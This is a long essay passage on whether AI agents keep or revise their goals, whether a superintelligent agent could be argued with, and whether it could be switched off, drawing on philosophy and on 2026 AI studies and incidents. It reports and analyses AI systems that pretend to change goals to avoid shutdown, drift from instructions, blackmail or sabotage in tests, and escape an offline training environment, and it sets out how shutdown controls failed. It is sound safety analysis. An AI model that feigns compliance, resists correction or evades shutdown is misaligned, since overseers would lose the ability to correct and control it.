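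The numbers hardly matter. Let u be the agent's present goal and v any other, and let A(u) and A(v) be what the agent would do if it had each. If it is good at choosing actions, then A(u) is the best it can do by the standard of u, so

u(A(u)) ≥ u(A(v))

Adopting v therefore can't help the agent achieve u, unless having a different goal has some effect apart from the agent's own later choices.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. He thinks that an agent able to rewrite its own software would study itself closely first, because a small mistake in its goal would spoil everything it did afterwards. Bostrom adds that the argument covers only final goals, so the paperclip agent would still switch from steel to plastic if plastic were cheaper. He also thinks that keeping its goal may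 matter more to a software agent than survival, since it loses little if its operators delete it while an exact copy keeps running.

People sometimes reason this way too. A vegetarian might refuse a pill that would make her enjoy meat and stop thinking it wrong to eat, even though she would be content afterwards.

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal, but designers could build one that doesn't. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to win games, it will protect that goal, but if its goal is to maximise the number on the counter, it can stop playing and increase the number directly. Likewise, an agent that tried to maximise whatever score its future self would award might adopt a goal that was very easy to satisfy.

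### Reasons to change a goal

Other people may reward an agent for changing. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a criminal AI might agree to "rehabilitation", adding respect for the law to its goals, to avoid imprisonment. Suppose the paperclip agent's operators threaten to shut it down unless it does this. It expects to make 600,000 paperclips as a law-abiding agent, none if they shut it down, and a million if it refuses and escapes. If p is its chance of escaping, it will agree when

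600,000 > 1,000,000p

or in other words when p is below 60%. It would do better still by only pretending to change, so the operators can rely on its agreement only if they can inspect its goals.

An agent may also change its goal to influence its enemies. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent could give itself a real desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter them from attacking. Once it had made the change, it would have the same reason to keep this desire as it had to keep its original goal, even after the danger had passed.

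Bostrom lists two further exceptions. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, or it might delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part would take more resources than its likely usefulness justifies.

A goal can also rest on a mistaken picture of the world, a problem for which Bostrom cites Peter de Blanc (2011). For example, an agent's makers might tell it to release as much phlogiston as possible, because they believe, as eighteenth-century chemists did, that this substance escapes from things as they burn. If the agent discovers that phlogiston doesn't exist, it could keep burning things, on the grounds that this is what its makers were referring to, or it could conclude that nothing it does matters. Its original goal may not settle the choice, because its makers never considered the question.

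This exception comes closest to growing up. A woman who has devoted her life to serving a god and then loses her faith is in a similar position, but she has friends, habits and other things she cares about to help her decide what to do next. The phlogiston agent may have nothing else to guide it, and the goal it settles on need not be any kinder than the first.

### Why people revise their goals

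People often let their final goals go, which is odd if keeping them is so clearly rational. Bostrom thinks this is partly because people do not know exactly what their final goals are, so what looks like a change may be a discovery. He also considers people who decide to have a child they expect to love for its own sake, though they may not care much for children now. Some of them may already want to become someone who loves in that way, or want the experience of being a parent, which brings the new goal with it. In either case the change serves something they already wanted, so it is consistent with the argument about paperclips.

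Dung's answer that people's real final goals are basic drives seems too narrow to cover the slave trader who becomes an abolitionist. He also argues that AI systems differ from people because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, the system's own reasoning plays no part in choosing the scoring rule. Dung thinks this rule determines the system's final goal, at least in a thin sense of "goal" that only describes patterns in what the system does.

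However, the scoring rule is outside the system. A network that learns to score well might come to pursue the score, something that was correlated with it in training, or nothing consistent. Dung is unsure how far his reasoning extends beyond reinforcement learning.

Both answers omit that people do not choose many of the ways they change. Children do not choose to grow up, and most six-year-olds would probably refuse if they had to judge adult life only by what they want now. They change because their brains develop and other people influence them. Developers can similarly change an AI's goals by training it further. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument concerns what an agent would choose, but a weak agent may get no choice.

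### Drift in language models

A language model working as an agent usually gets its goal from a system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before starting. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether four models would stick to their goal when running a simulated investment fund. They told the models either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and sent news and emails that favoured the other aim. A drift score of 0.2 means, for example, that a model put 60% of its budget into the right shares when it would have put in 80% without the pressure. When the instructions simply told the models to maximise profits, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

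In another version, the models had to pursue profits first so that they could reduce emissions later. The danger is that they come to pursue profit for its own sake, as when someone takes a bank job to pay for charity work and never leaves. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of making money, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. Arike and colleagues suspect that models copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the money-making rounds with a single meaningless message of the same length. When they kept the rounds but replaced the models' replies with random text, drift increased with the number of rounds. They call this evidence only suggestive.

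Newer models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently across the experiments. When the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt halfway through, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. This could be an agent defending its goal, but it could equally be a model that had not noticed the new instructions or was copying what it had done before.

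Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* that whether an agent drifts from a goal depends on what the goal is. They gave three coding agents a series of 12 tasks, with instructions that favoured one value over another and code comments that argued for the other value. In one test, the instructions told the agents to save time by skipping a security check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was disobeying that instruction in every run. It hardly drifted when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Drift was not always towards caution, though, as Grok Code Fast 1 gave way to comments urging it to stop anonymising people's data.

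These results show why a goal in a system prompt is a poor example of a final goal. An employee who refuses an order to skip a security check has not changed her values, and may be acting on them. GPT-5 mini's drift from its instructions could likewise reflect stable preferences acquired in training. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in prompts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives.

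A model can also remember a goal without following it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes models that repeatedly revised a proposal under pressure. When asked, they could still state the requirements correctly, even though their proposals no longer met them.

Some models have acted to keep their values under training, though *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that this behavior decreased greatly when researchers removed explicit information about the threat to those values.

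Researchers have also let models rewrite their own values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments on six models, in which a shared core of values survived repeated rewriting and no model adopted harmful ones. This is consistent with goal preservation, though the experiments measured what the models wrote about their values, not how they behaved. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different sets of values. When the agents could edit those values, the differences between their scores on a programming test shrank to about a third. If the agents had guarded their initial values as the paperclip agent would, the differences should have remained.

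### Failing the same way or a different way each time

An agent can only preserve a goal if it has one that lasts from one action to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic and several other institutions, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Suppose a model answers the same question 30 times and the right answer is C. If it says B every time, its error is all bias. If it gives a different wrong answer on each attempt, much of its error is variance. The researchers split the error into these parts,

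error = bias² + variance

and defined incoherence as the share due to variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became, even when they were attempting the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal steadily.

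Incoherence in this sense can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If an old model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, its incoherence is 25%. If a new model has 5 of each, its incoherence is 50%, although its variance has halved. Inconsistent answers also don't necessarily come from inconsistent goals, since a burglar may try a different window every night with the same goal.

The study's evidence about bad goals is limited because its tasks had clear right answers and, the researchers believe, training had not rewarded the models for anything seriously different. They accept that where developers do reward the wrong thing, bias might come to dominate as models improve. They also found that averaging several attempts reduced variance, as expected from statistical theory. An agent can't average irreversible actions, but it could check its plans several times before acting.

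Models can also become unstable in another way during very long tasks, losing their purpose without outgrowing it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered.

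### What the two intuitions are worth

Some people expect an AI to keep its purpose because appliances do. They would expect this whether or not it was true of superintelligent agents, so their expectation is very little evidence. The argument about paperclips is better support, and it applies equally to the agent that only wants digits of pi. But it implies that an agent would keep whatever goal it has when it becomes able to protect that goal, which may not be the goal its makers intended. If its makers had wanted the work done well, but training had left the agent wanting people to praise its work, it would have a reason to protect its desire for praise.

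The expectation that an agent would outgrow a silly goal is less justified, since the pi agent need not share the standard by which people find its goal silly. Better reasons to think that an AI's goals might change include the exceptions above and the possibility that a network trained on human writing would imitate a person who reconsiders their goals. But such a change might not be an improvement, since people also grow bitter or lose interest in causes they once served well. GPT-5 mini's drift towards security may look like maturing, but only to someone who already thinks security matters more than speed.

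Both expectations could also be partly right. An agent's goals might change repeatedly during training, while it is too weak or incoherent to protect them, and then stay fixed once it is capable enough to see what it would lose by changing them. In that case, the drift in today's models would be no reason to expect a superintelligent agent's goals to change.

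## Whether a superintelligent agent could be reasoned with or morally persuaded

An agent that protects its goals might still listen to people. Many people would expect a superintelligent agent to listen better than they do, because it could follow every step of an argument and pride wouldn't stop it from admitting it was wrong. This may be true for only some kinds of argument.

### One message to the pi agent

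Suppose the agent that only wants digits of pi is about to take over a hospital's computers, and the hospital's director can send it one message. She could tell it that the computers are twenty years old and would add almost nothing to its output. She would be correcting a mistaken belief, which works only if the belief affects the agent's plans, the agent changes its beliefs when it gets new evidence, and it has some reason to trust her, since she might well say the same if the computers were new. If the message works, the agent leaves the hospital alone because doing so serves its goal of computing pi.

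She could instead offer it a bargain, such as the use of a university's computers if it stays away. This can work only if the agent wants something she can provide or withhold, and expects to do better by dealing with her than by taking what it wants. The agent also has to expect her to keep her word, and she needs some reason to think it will keep its own.

Suppose someone tries to dissuade a superintelligent agent from an action by telling it that patients will die. The agent already knows this, but the message might still persuade it morally if it cares about the patients, or about something else, such as fairness, that would lead it to spare them once it thought the matter through. If it cares about nothing of the kind, the message can succeed only if reasoning alone can make an agent care, which philosophers dispute.

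In everyday life, one sentence often informs a person, warns him of consequences for himself and appeals to his conscience. If a nurse tells an electrician that patients will die if he cuts a cable, he learns something he did not know, realises that he could go to prison, and is horrified. He puts down his pliers, and people say that he listened to reason without needing to ask whether the fact, the threat of prison or the horror stopped him.

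A superintelligent agent would have few mistaken beliefs that people could correct, though they might know things it doesn't, such as what they have hidden from it. Correcting its beliefs would change its behavior much more if its final goal were to do what people want. If people then told it, "We don't want you to use the hospital's computers," it would learn something about how to achieve its goal. An agent whose final goal was to calculate digits of pi could believe the same statement and keep using the computers.

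### Why a plea seems likely to work

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly as a social skill. People use it to justify themselves, to convince others and to judge what others tell them. Mercier and Sperber think this explains why people are bad at finding flaws in their own arguments and much better at finding them in other people's.

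One of their examples is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Roughly one person in ten solves this alone, but most small groups solve it by discussing it, because someone who has the right answer can usually convince the rest.

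People who argue usually share more than the ability to reason. Suppose a man refuses to let his neighbour use his well during a drought, and she reminds him that she shared hers last year. Her argument has a good chance of persuading him, because he dislikes feeling ungrateful, the rest of the village will hear about it, and he may need her well again. The same argument could fail with a man who had no such feelings, no reputation to lose and no need of anyone's well.

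*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research suggesting that, even among people, reasoned persuasion often fails to change moral positions when it has no emotional resonance. When a moral argument does succeed, people may credit its logic for a change that the listener's feelings produced.

The hospital director could make the same mistake about the pi agent. If she imagines being the agent and reading her own message, she will feel pity for the patients and predict that the agent will relent. But she would feel that pity whatever the agent was like, so it isn't evidence that the agent would feel it too.

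*No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, suggests another source for the intuition. Yudkowsky argues that people think of programming a computer as giving orders to a servant, who might refuse orders that seem unreasonable. They therefore imagine a "ghost in the machine" whose good sense the right argument could reach, however bad the code is. He replies that the AI is the code itself, so there is nobody else inside to appeal to.

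### The little grey man

Yudkowsky concludes that no argument would convince every possible mind. Part of his case is that there are so many possible minds that any claim about all of them has an enormous number of chances to be false. This part is weak, because a claim about all triangles can be true however many triangles there are.

Yudkowsky's argument from physics is better. He writes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds". A mind accepts an argument through a physical process. Suppose that in one machine this process includes a transistor outputting +3 volts. An engineer could build an almost identical machine in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Given the same argument, the second machine rejects it. A universally convincing argument would have to stop the grey man, but nothing built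 into the machine would let it do so.

He applies this to reasoning from evidence as well. Two minds watch someone draw five balls from a barrel, four red and one white. One of them uses Laplace's rule of succession and puts the chance that the next ball is red at

(4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7

The other started with different assumptions about the barrel and puts the probability at 2/7. Both have followed Bayes' theorem correctly. Nobody can settle the disagreement by asking what a mind with no assumptions would conclude, because such a thing, which Yudkowsky compares to a rock, would not reason.

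Critics find all this true but trivial, because it also holds for logic and arithmetic. Lewis Carroll made the point about logic in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts A, and accepts that if A is true then B is true, but will not accept B. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that anyone who grants those two things must grant B, but the Tortoise still won't accept B. An engineer could likewise put a grey man in a calculator and make it display 2 + 2 = 5. Yet nobody concludes that arithmetic is a matter of taste, or that a superintelligent agent might be unable to add. People who hope to reason with such an agent are thinking of rational minds, not of every machine an engineer could sabotage.

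This is a good reply to anyone who uses Yudkowsky's claim as a short proof that morality is arbitrary, but it is less help to the hospital director. The pi agent has to accept arithmetic to get its digits right, and it has to respond to evidence to judge where to find electricity. Similarly, if most of the balls in the barrel are red, the mind that says 2/7 will keep losing bets. An agent can't become superintelligent without accepting many good arguments of this kind, but it can ignore the director's plea and still compute just as many digits of pi.

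Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from a fuller kind of rationality, which skill at planning and science does not guarantee. A person who will not accept a good moral argument might be called irrational in this fuller sense.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that an agent is open to moral argument only if its design or training made it so. He allows that designers could build an AI that reviews its own code and hands it back if it finds a fault, but the AI would judge the code by the standards they had given it. Developers might well succeed in building an agent that is open to moral argument, since they aim for minds people can work with.

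### Reasons that start from nothing

The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a similar conclusion about people in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). In his view, someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what already motivates him. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires. His claim is about reasons, while the moral internalism in Häggström's argument is about moral judgements.

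Williams gives the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the petrol in front of him is gin. The man has no reason to drink it, and he would agree if he knew the facts. Deliberation can do more than correct factual mistakes, because someone who vividly imagines a visit to an old friend may discover that he wants to go. But it has to start from some motive the person already has. In a later essay, Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that would lead him to treat her better, however long he thought about it. Williams is willing to call him brutal, but not to say that he has a reason to be nicer.

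Williams's view implies that the pi agent has no reason to spare the patients. Even if he is wrong and it does have a reason, that reason may never affect what it does.

Christine Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian view, replied in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). She accepts that reasons must be able to move people, but only to the extent that those people are rational. A man in a rage may fail to take an obvious step toward his own goal, and we would not conclude that he had no reason to take it. Similarly, the husband's indifference may show that he is not fully rational, rather than that he has no reason to be kind. Whether reason can produce moral motives depends on whether it requires people to follow moral principles, and Korsgaard thinks Williams assumed that it does not.

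In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tried to show that anyone who values anything must value the humanity of everyone. People can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and they answer by relying on some idea of who they are, such as a mother or a citizen. They need some such identity because they are human beings, who can't act without reasons, so anyone who values anything has to value their own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that people share reasons by their nature, so they must value the humanity of others too.

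G. A. Cohen objected in the same book that a Mafioso could reflect on who he is and find that it requires him to be loyal and ruthless. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso had not reflected far enough. The pi agent may not begin to reflect in this way, since it can compare plans by how many digits they produce without asking whether digits are worth having. If it did ask, and came to value its own ability to reason, it would still have to move from valuing itself to valuing others, a step that many philosophers reject in the human case.

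David Enoch raised a more general problem in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). If Korsgaard is right that nothing counts as an agent unless it is committed to certain values, then something without that commitment would be what Enoch calls a "shmagent". It could do nearly everything an agent does, presumably including taking over a hospital's computers, and it could ask why it should care that it isn't an agent. The Kantian argument may still be sound, but people who rely on it for their safety need to know both what reason requires and that the machine will be moved by it.

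### Knowing without caring

Psychopaths are the usual example of people who know right from wrong and do not care, but the evidence for this is mixed. In 1995, James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other men in British secure hospitals. He asked them, for example, whether it would be all right for a child to hit another child, or to talk in class, if the teacher had said there was no rule against it. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would not. Blair's psychopaths hardly distinguished the two, which suggests that they did not fully grasp what makes a moral rule different. Oddly, though, they treated talking in class as if it were as wrong as hitting, which may be because they wanted to be released and thought it wise to condemn everything.

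Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive in 2012. They told 109 prisoners beforehand that most people would consider exactly half of the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, so a prisoner who condemned every act would misclassify half of them. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, although those with certain emotional deficits did slightly worse.

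In "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care" (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. This supports the first half of the title. They did not measure how much anyone cared, so they inferred the second half from what is generally known about psychopaths. In 2018, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined the results of many studies and found that psychopathy is associated with unusual moral judgement, but only weakly.

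Other researchers dispute the claim that psychopaths cannot care. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of one hand hurting another. Their brains responded less than other people's when they just watched, but the difference shrank a good deal when the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt. The offenders may have a capacity for empathy that they seldom use.

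Together, these studies make it likely that some people understand morality much better than they act on it. That is some evidence against the idea that any agent that understands ethics well enough must be motivated to follow it. But a psychopath still has a human brain, and if Meffert and colleagues are right, a plea may sometimes move him. Nobody gave the pi agent a motive that a plea could appeal to. We also can't use the human evidence to estimate how often a machine would understand morality without being motivated by it, because that depends on how developers train it.

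### What a stronger party will accept

A bargain does not require the agent to care about anyone, which makes it look like the safer hope. Suppose the agent and humanity are dividing a stock of resources, and call the whole stock 1. If they fight, the agent gets everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the conflict costs it c whoever wins. On average it gets p − c by fighting, so it will accept any share of at least

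p − c

The political scientist James Fearon used a model of this kind in 1995 to ask why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have done. Here are the agent's terms as it becomes stronger:

| Agent's chance of winning (p) | Cost of conflict to the agent (c) | Smallest share it accepts | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
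| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

People can reasonably hope for more than half in the first row but get 2% at most in the third, even though the agent is just as willing to make a deal. Anyone who expects a superintelligent agent to compromise as reasonable parties do may be picturing the first row, since few people have ever negotiated with someone who was almost certain to beat them and would lose almost nothing in doing so.

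Two per cent could still be plenty. If the stock were all the energy the sun gives off, people would have billions of times what they use now. But they would need the deal to last, and the model shows why it might not. Suppose the agent starts in the first row and people would also lose 0.2 by fighting, whether or not they won. They win with probability 0.4, so fighting would get them 0.2 on average. If they agree to an equal split and the agent later grows to the third row, it can reopen the deal and leave them with 0.02. People who foresaw this would do better to fight at the start, unless something could make the agent keep the deal.

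The agent would have a similar worry if people could retrain it after it had done its part. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to own property and enforce contracts, so that both sides would have more to gain from peace. This might work well with systems that courts can still control, but in the third row it is unclear who would enforce a contract against the agent.

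David Hume described the end of this progression in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. Hume thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice and property would not apply between us, because both depend on each side having something to gain from restraint. With a superintelligent agent, people could be the weak creatures. In the model, people's resentment matters only through c, the cost they can impose, so they can demand less as c falls.

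Hume's creatures could still rely on human compassion, though he wrote that Europeans who thought themselves far superior to Indians had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". If a superintelligent agent has no compassion, people with nothing left to bargain with cannot fall back on a moral appeal.

### Arguing with today's models

Developers do try to give current models moral reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and explains most of its rules so that Claude can understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it. It also says that Claude should never undermine legitimate human oversight, even if someone has convinced Claude that doing so would be right and Claude feels sure of its reasoning. It explains that training is imperfect and may have left Claude with mistaken values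 that Claude cannot detect.

If any persuasive argument could change an agent's mind, whoever argued best could control it. People therefore want an agent that only good arguments convince, but they would have to build it while still unsure which moral arguments are good.

Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, where giving reasons seems to help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resists a similar temptation, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its choice in terms of its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

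A much smaller set of examples worked as well or better. In these, a user could get something by breaking the rules, and the assistant, which faces no temptation itself, gives the user careful advice. Training on these examples brought the rate down to about 1%. Claude had first rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%.

These are large changes in behavior, and the advice examples were quite unlike the tests. But training adjusted the network until it produced answers like the examples. The model did not weigh the reasons and decide to accept them, as a person might after reading a book on ethics. The explanations may have worked because they described the assistant's intended character more fully than the actions alone did. Kutasov and colleagues have therefore found a good way to give a model motives, but we can't tell from their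 results whether a model that already had other motives, and could protect them, would give them up after hearing the same reasons.

Language models change their moral answers in conversation, often for no good reason. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine mostly older models questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people preferred one of the answers, without saying why. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the preferred answer was right and abandoned 32% of their right answers when it was wrong. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. They conclude that the models could not distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

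The moral result is weaker than it looks, because before any hint the models agreed with the benchmark on 50% of the moral questions, the score they would have got by guessing. If their answers were so weakly related to the benchmark's, it is not surprising that they moved towards it as often as away from it. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the models changed more than a third of their moral answers, on average, without being given an argument.

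Irrelevant details can also change what models say. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, found that adding emotion to a description reversed up to 20% of models' judgements, though more capable models were less susceptible. The people they tested did not show the same pattern. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that emotional but irrelevant context changed how likely models were to choose to help others, and compares this to similar effects in people. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models mostly kept their verdicts on everyday quarrels after small edits to the text, but often changed them when the story was told from a different point of view. Meincke and colleagues (2025) found that persuasion techniques that work on people also made a model more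 likely to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Training a model to argue better does not necessarily improve its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments it rated highly itself. Afterwards it gave firmer verdicts. On difficult dilemmas from another source, it changed its answer in 6.6% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%. But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, accepted users' framing slightly more, and got the moral of a fable right 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. The researchers had expected better arguments to bring better judgement. They tested only one small model, which acted as its own judge, and a better judge might have produced a better result.

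These conversational experiments all measured what models say. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) does too, but its design is closer to real argument. Two AI agents who disagree about a dilemma argue for up to five turns each and rate their own position after every turn. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, which tested what the model did. Telling the model that its target was a real person did not reduce its attacks, but when the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

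The contrast is hard to interpret. The model often claimed, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated, so it may not have taken in the evidence. Or the evidence may have changed its answers to questions but not how it pursued its task. Either way, an instruction usually stopped the model, while information that would have stopped most people did not. This suggests that it responded more to orders than to the reasons behind them, at least in long and difficult tasks. To find out whether any model responds to moral argument as such, researchers would have to give it sound and unsound arguments that were equally fluent and watch what it did.

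### The plea without a human listener

People would expect a superintelligent agent to listen to a moral plea whether or not it would, so their expectation is hardly any evidence that it would. The pi agent could understand everything it was told about the patients and find none of it relevant to pi.

The broader feeling that a very intelligent agent would listen to reason is only partly a projection, though. The pi agent would listen carefully to anyone who showed it a faster way to calculate digits or a mistake in its plans. People have good reason to link intelligence with openness to evidence, and this may partly explain the intuition. They go wrong when they assume that an agent that would admit a mistake about computers would also admit a moral mistake about hospitals. The agent would also consider an offer, but only on terms that reflect how much people could help or harm it.

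Korsgaard's argument, like the one from moral realism, cannot be debunked in this way, because she means it to apply to anything that can reflect on its reasons. A separate argument applies to today's assistants. If training on human writing has given them something like the concerns that moral arguments appeal to, those arguments might work on them for much the same reason that they work on people. Researchers can only find that out by studying the models.

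They would also need evidence beyond the model's own statements that it had been convinced. A superintelligent agent that wanted people to leave it alone would have a strong reason to tell the director that she had convinced it, whether or not she had. It would probably also be much better at persuading her than she was at persuading it.

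## Whether it could always be switched off

If a superintelligent agent ignored every plea, many people would expect to be able to turn it off. In a BBC radio lecture in May 1951, Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought we should feel humbled even so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a mathematical study of when a machine would let people switch it off, quotes the remark at the start. Turing was not confident that switching machines off would work. In another talk that year, quoted by Information Age, he said that at some stage we should have to "expect the machines to take control".

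Others have been more confident that an AI could be switched off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine turning against them and start switching off computers. He thought a race in which the AI keeps moving to new computers until nobody can stop it sounded like a film. Yann LeCun thinks an AI would have no reason to resist unless someone gave it one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more careful in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They doubt that AI will escape human control, but they rely on many safeguards, such as circuit breakers and limits on what a system can access, rather than a single switch.

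### Why a switch seems enough

Most adults have switched off thousands of machines without any of them resisting. A kettle has no plans that turning it off would interrupt. People who picture a superintelligent agent as this kind of tool, a form of mechanomorphism, will expect it to stay idle until someone uses it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a machine doesn't have to be alive to keep running when someone cuts the power, as a hospital's backup generator already does.

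People also tend to overestimate how much they control. In "The Illusion of Control" (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer describes selling one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, some of whom chose their own ticket while others were given one. When later asked to sell their tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, though choosing a ticket did not improve the chance of winning. In Langer's view, people feel skilful where only luck matters because choice and familiarity normally go with skill.

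An experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) is closer to the case of an off switch. Students pressed a button or left it alone, saw whether a green light came on, and then judged how much control they had over the light. In one version it came on 75% of the time whatever they did, but students who were not depressed still thought they had a good deal of control.

Unlike a lottery ticket, an off switch normally does give its holder control, so these results don't show that people are wrong to think they can switch off their laptops. They do suggest that people would be slow to notice if a switch stopped giving them control. An agent that stopped when asked only because stopping suited it would look exactly like an agent under control. Researchers could test whether an illusion of control contributes to the intuition by asking one group how likely a shutdown is to succeed if they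 hold the switch themselves, and another group how likely it is if an equally skilled stranger holds it.

The person at the switch also has to be willing to use it, and most people think they would be hard to persuade. In 2008, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton had students read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana. The students judged fairly accurately how much the theories would influence their classmates, but underestimated how much their own opinions had moved. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to spot advertisements that use fake experts. The lesson worked much better when the researchers first showed the students that such an advertisement had fooled them personally.

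Yudkowsky tried something similar in 2002 with two people who were sure that no argument could make them release a dangerous AI. He played an AI confined to a computer, they played its guards, and they exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. Both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes and won one. He has never published what he said, and five volunteers in a game with no real danger are weak evidence about how trained guards would behave. Still, at least two people were wrong to feel certain that they could resist persuasion, even by a human.

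### Pauses, recalls and copies

The best evidence for the intuition is that people keep stopping AI systems. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that the company had meant to keep offline. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. These pauses were expensive for a company with strong competitors, so they are better evidence than a promise to pause would be.

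OpenAI also has a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and also does so if the system itself breaks down.

But the 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to act. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in the September incident, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under a procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff must pause a run immediately if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false (Fortune, 2026). None of these reports describes the model as trying to prevent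 the shutdown, so ordinary failures of software and organisation are enough to explain the delay, but an agent that did try would have had nearly three hours to do so.

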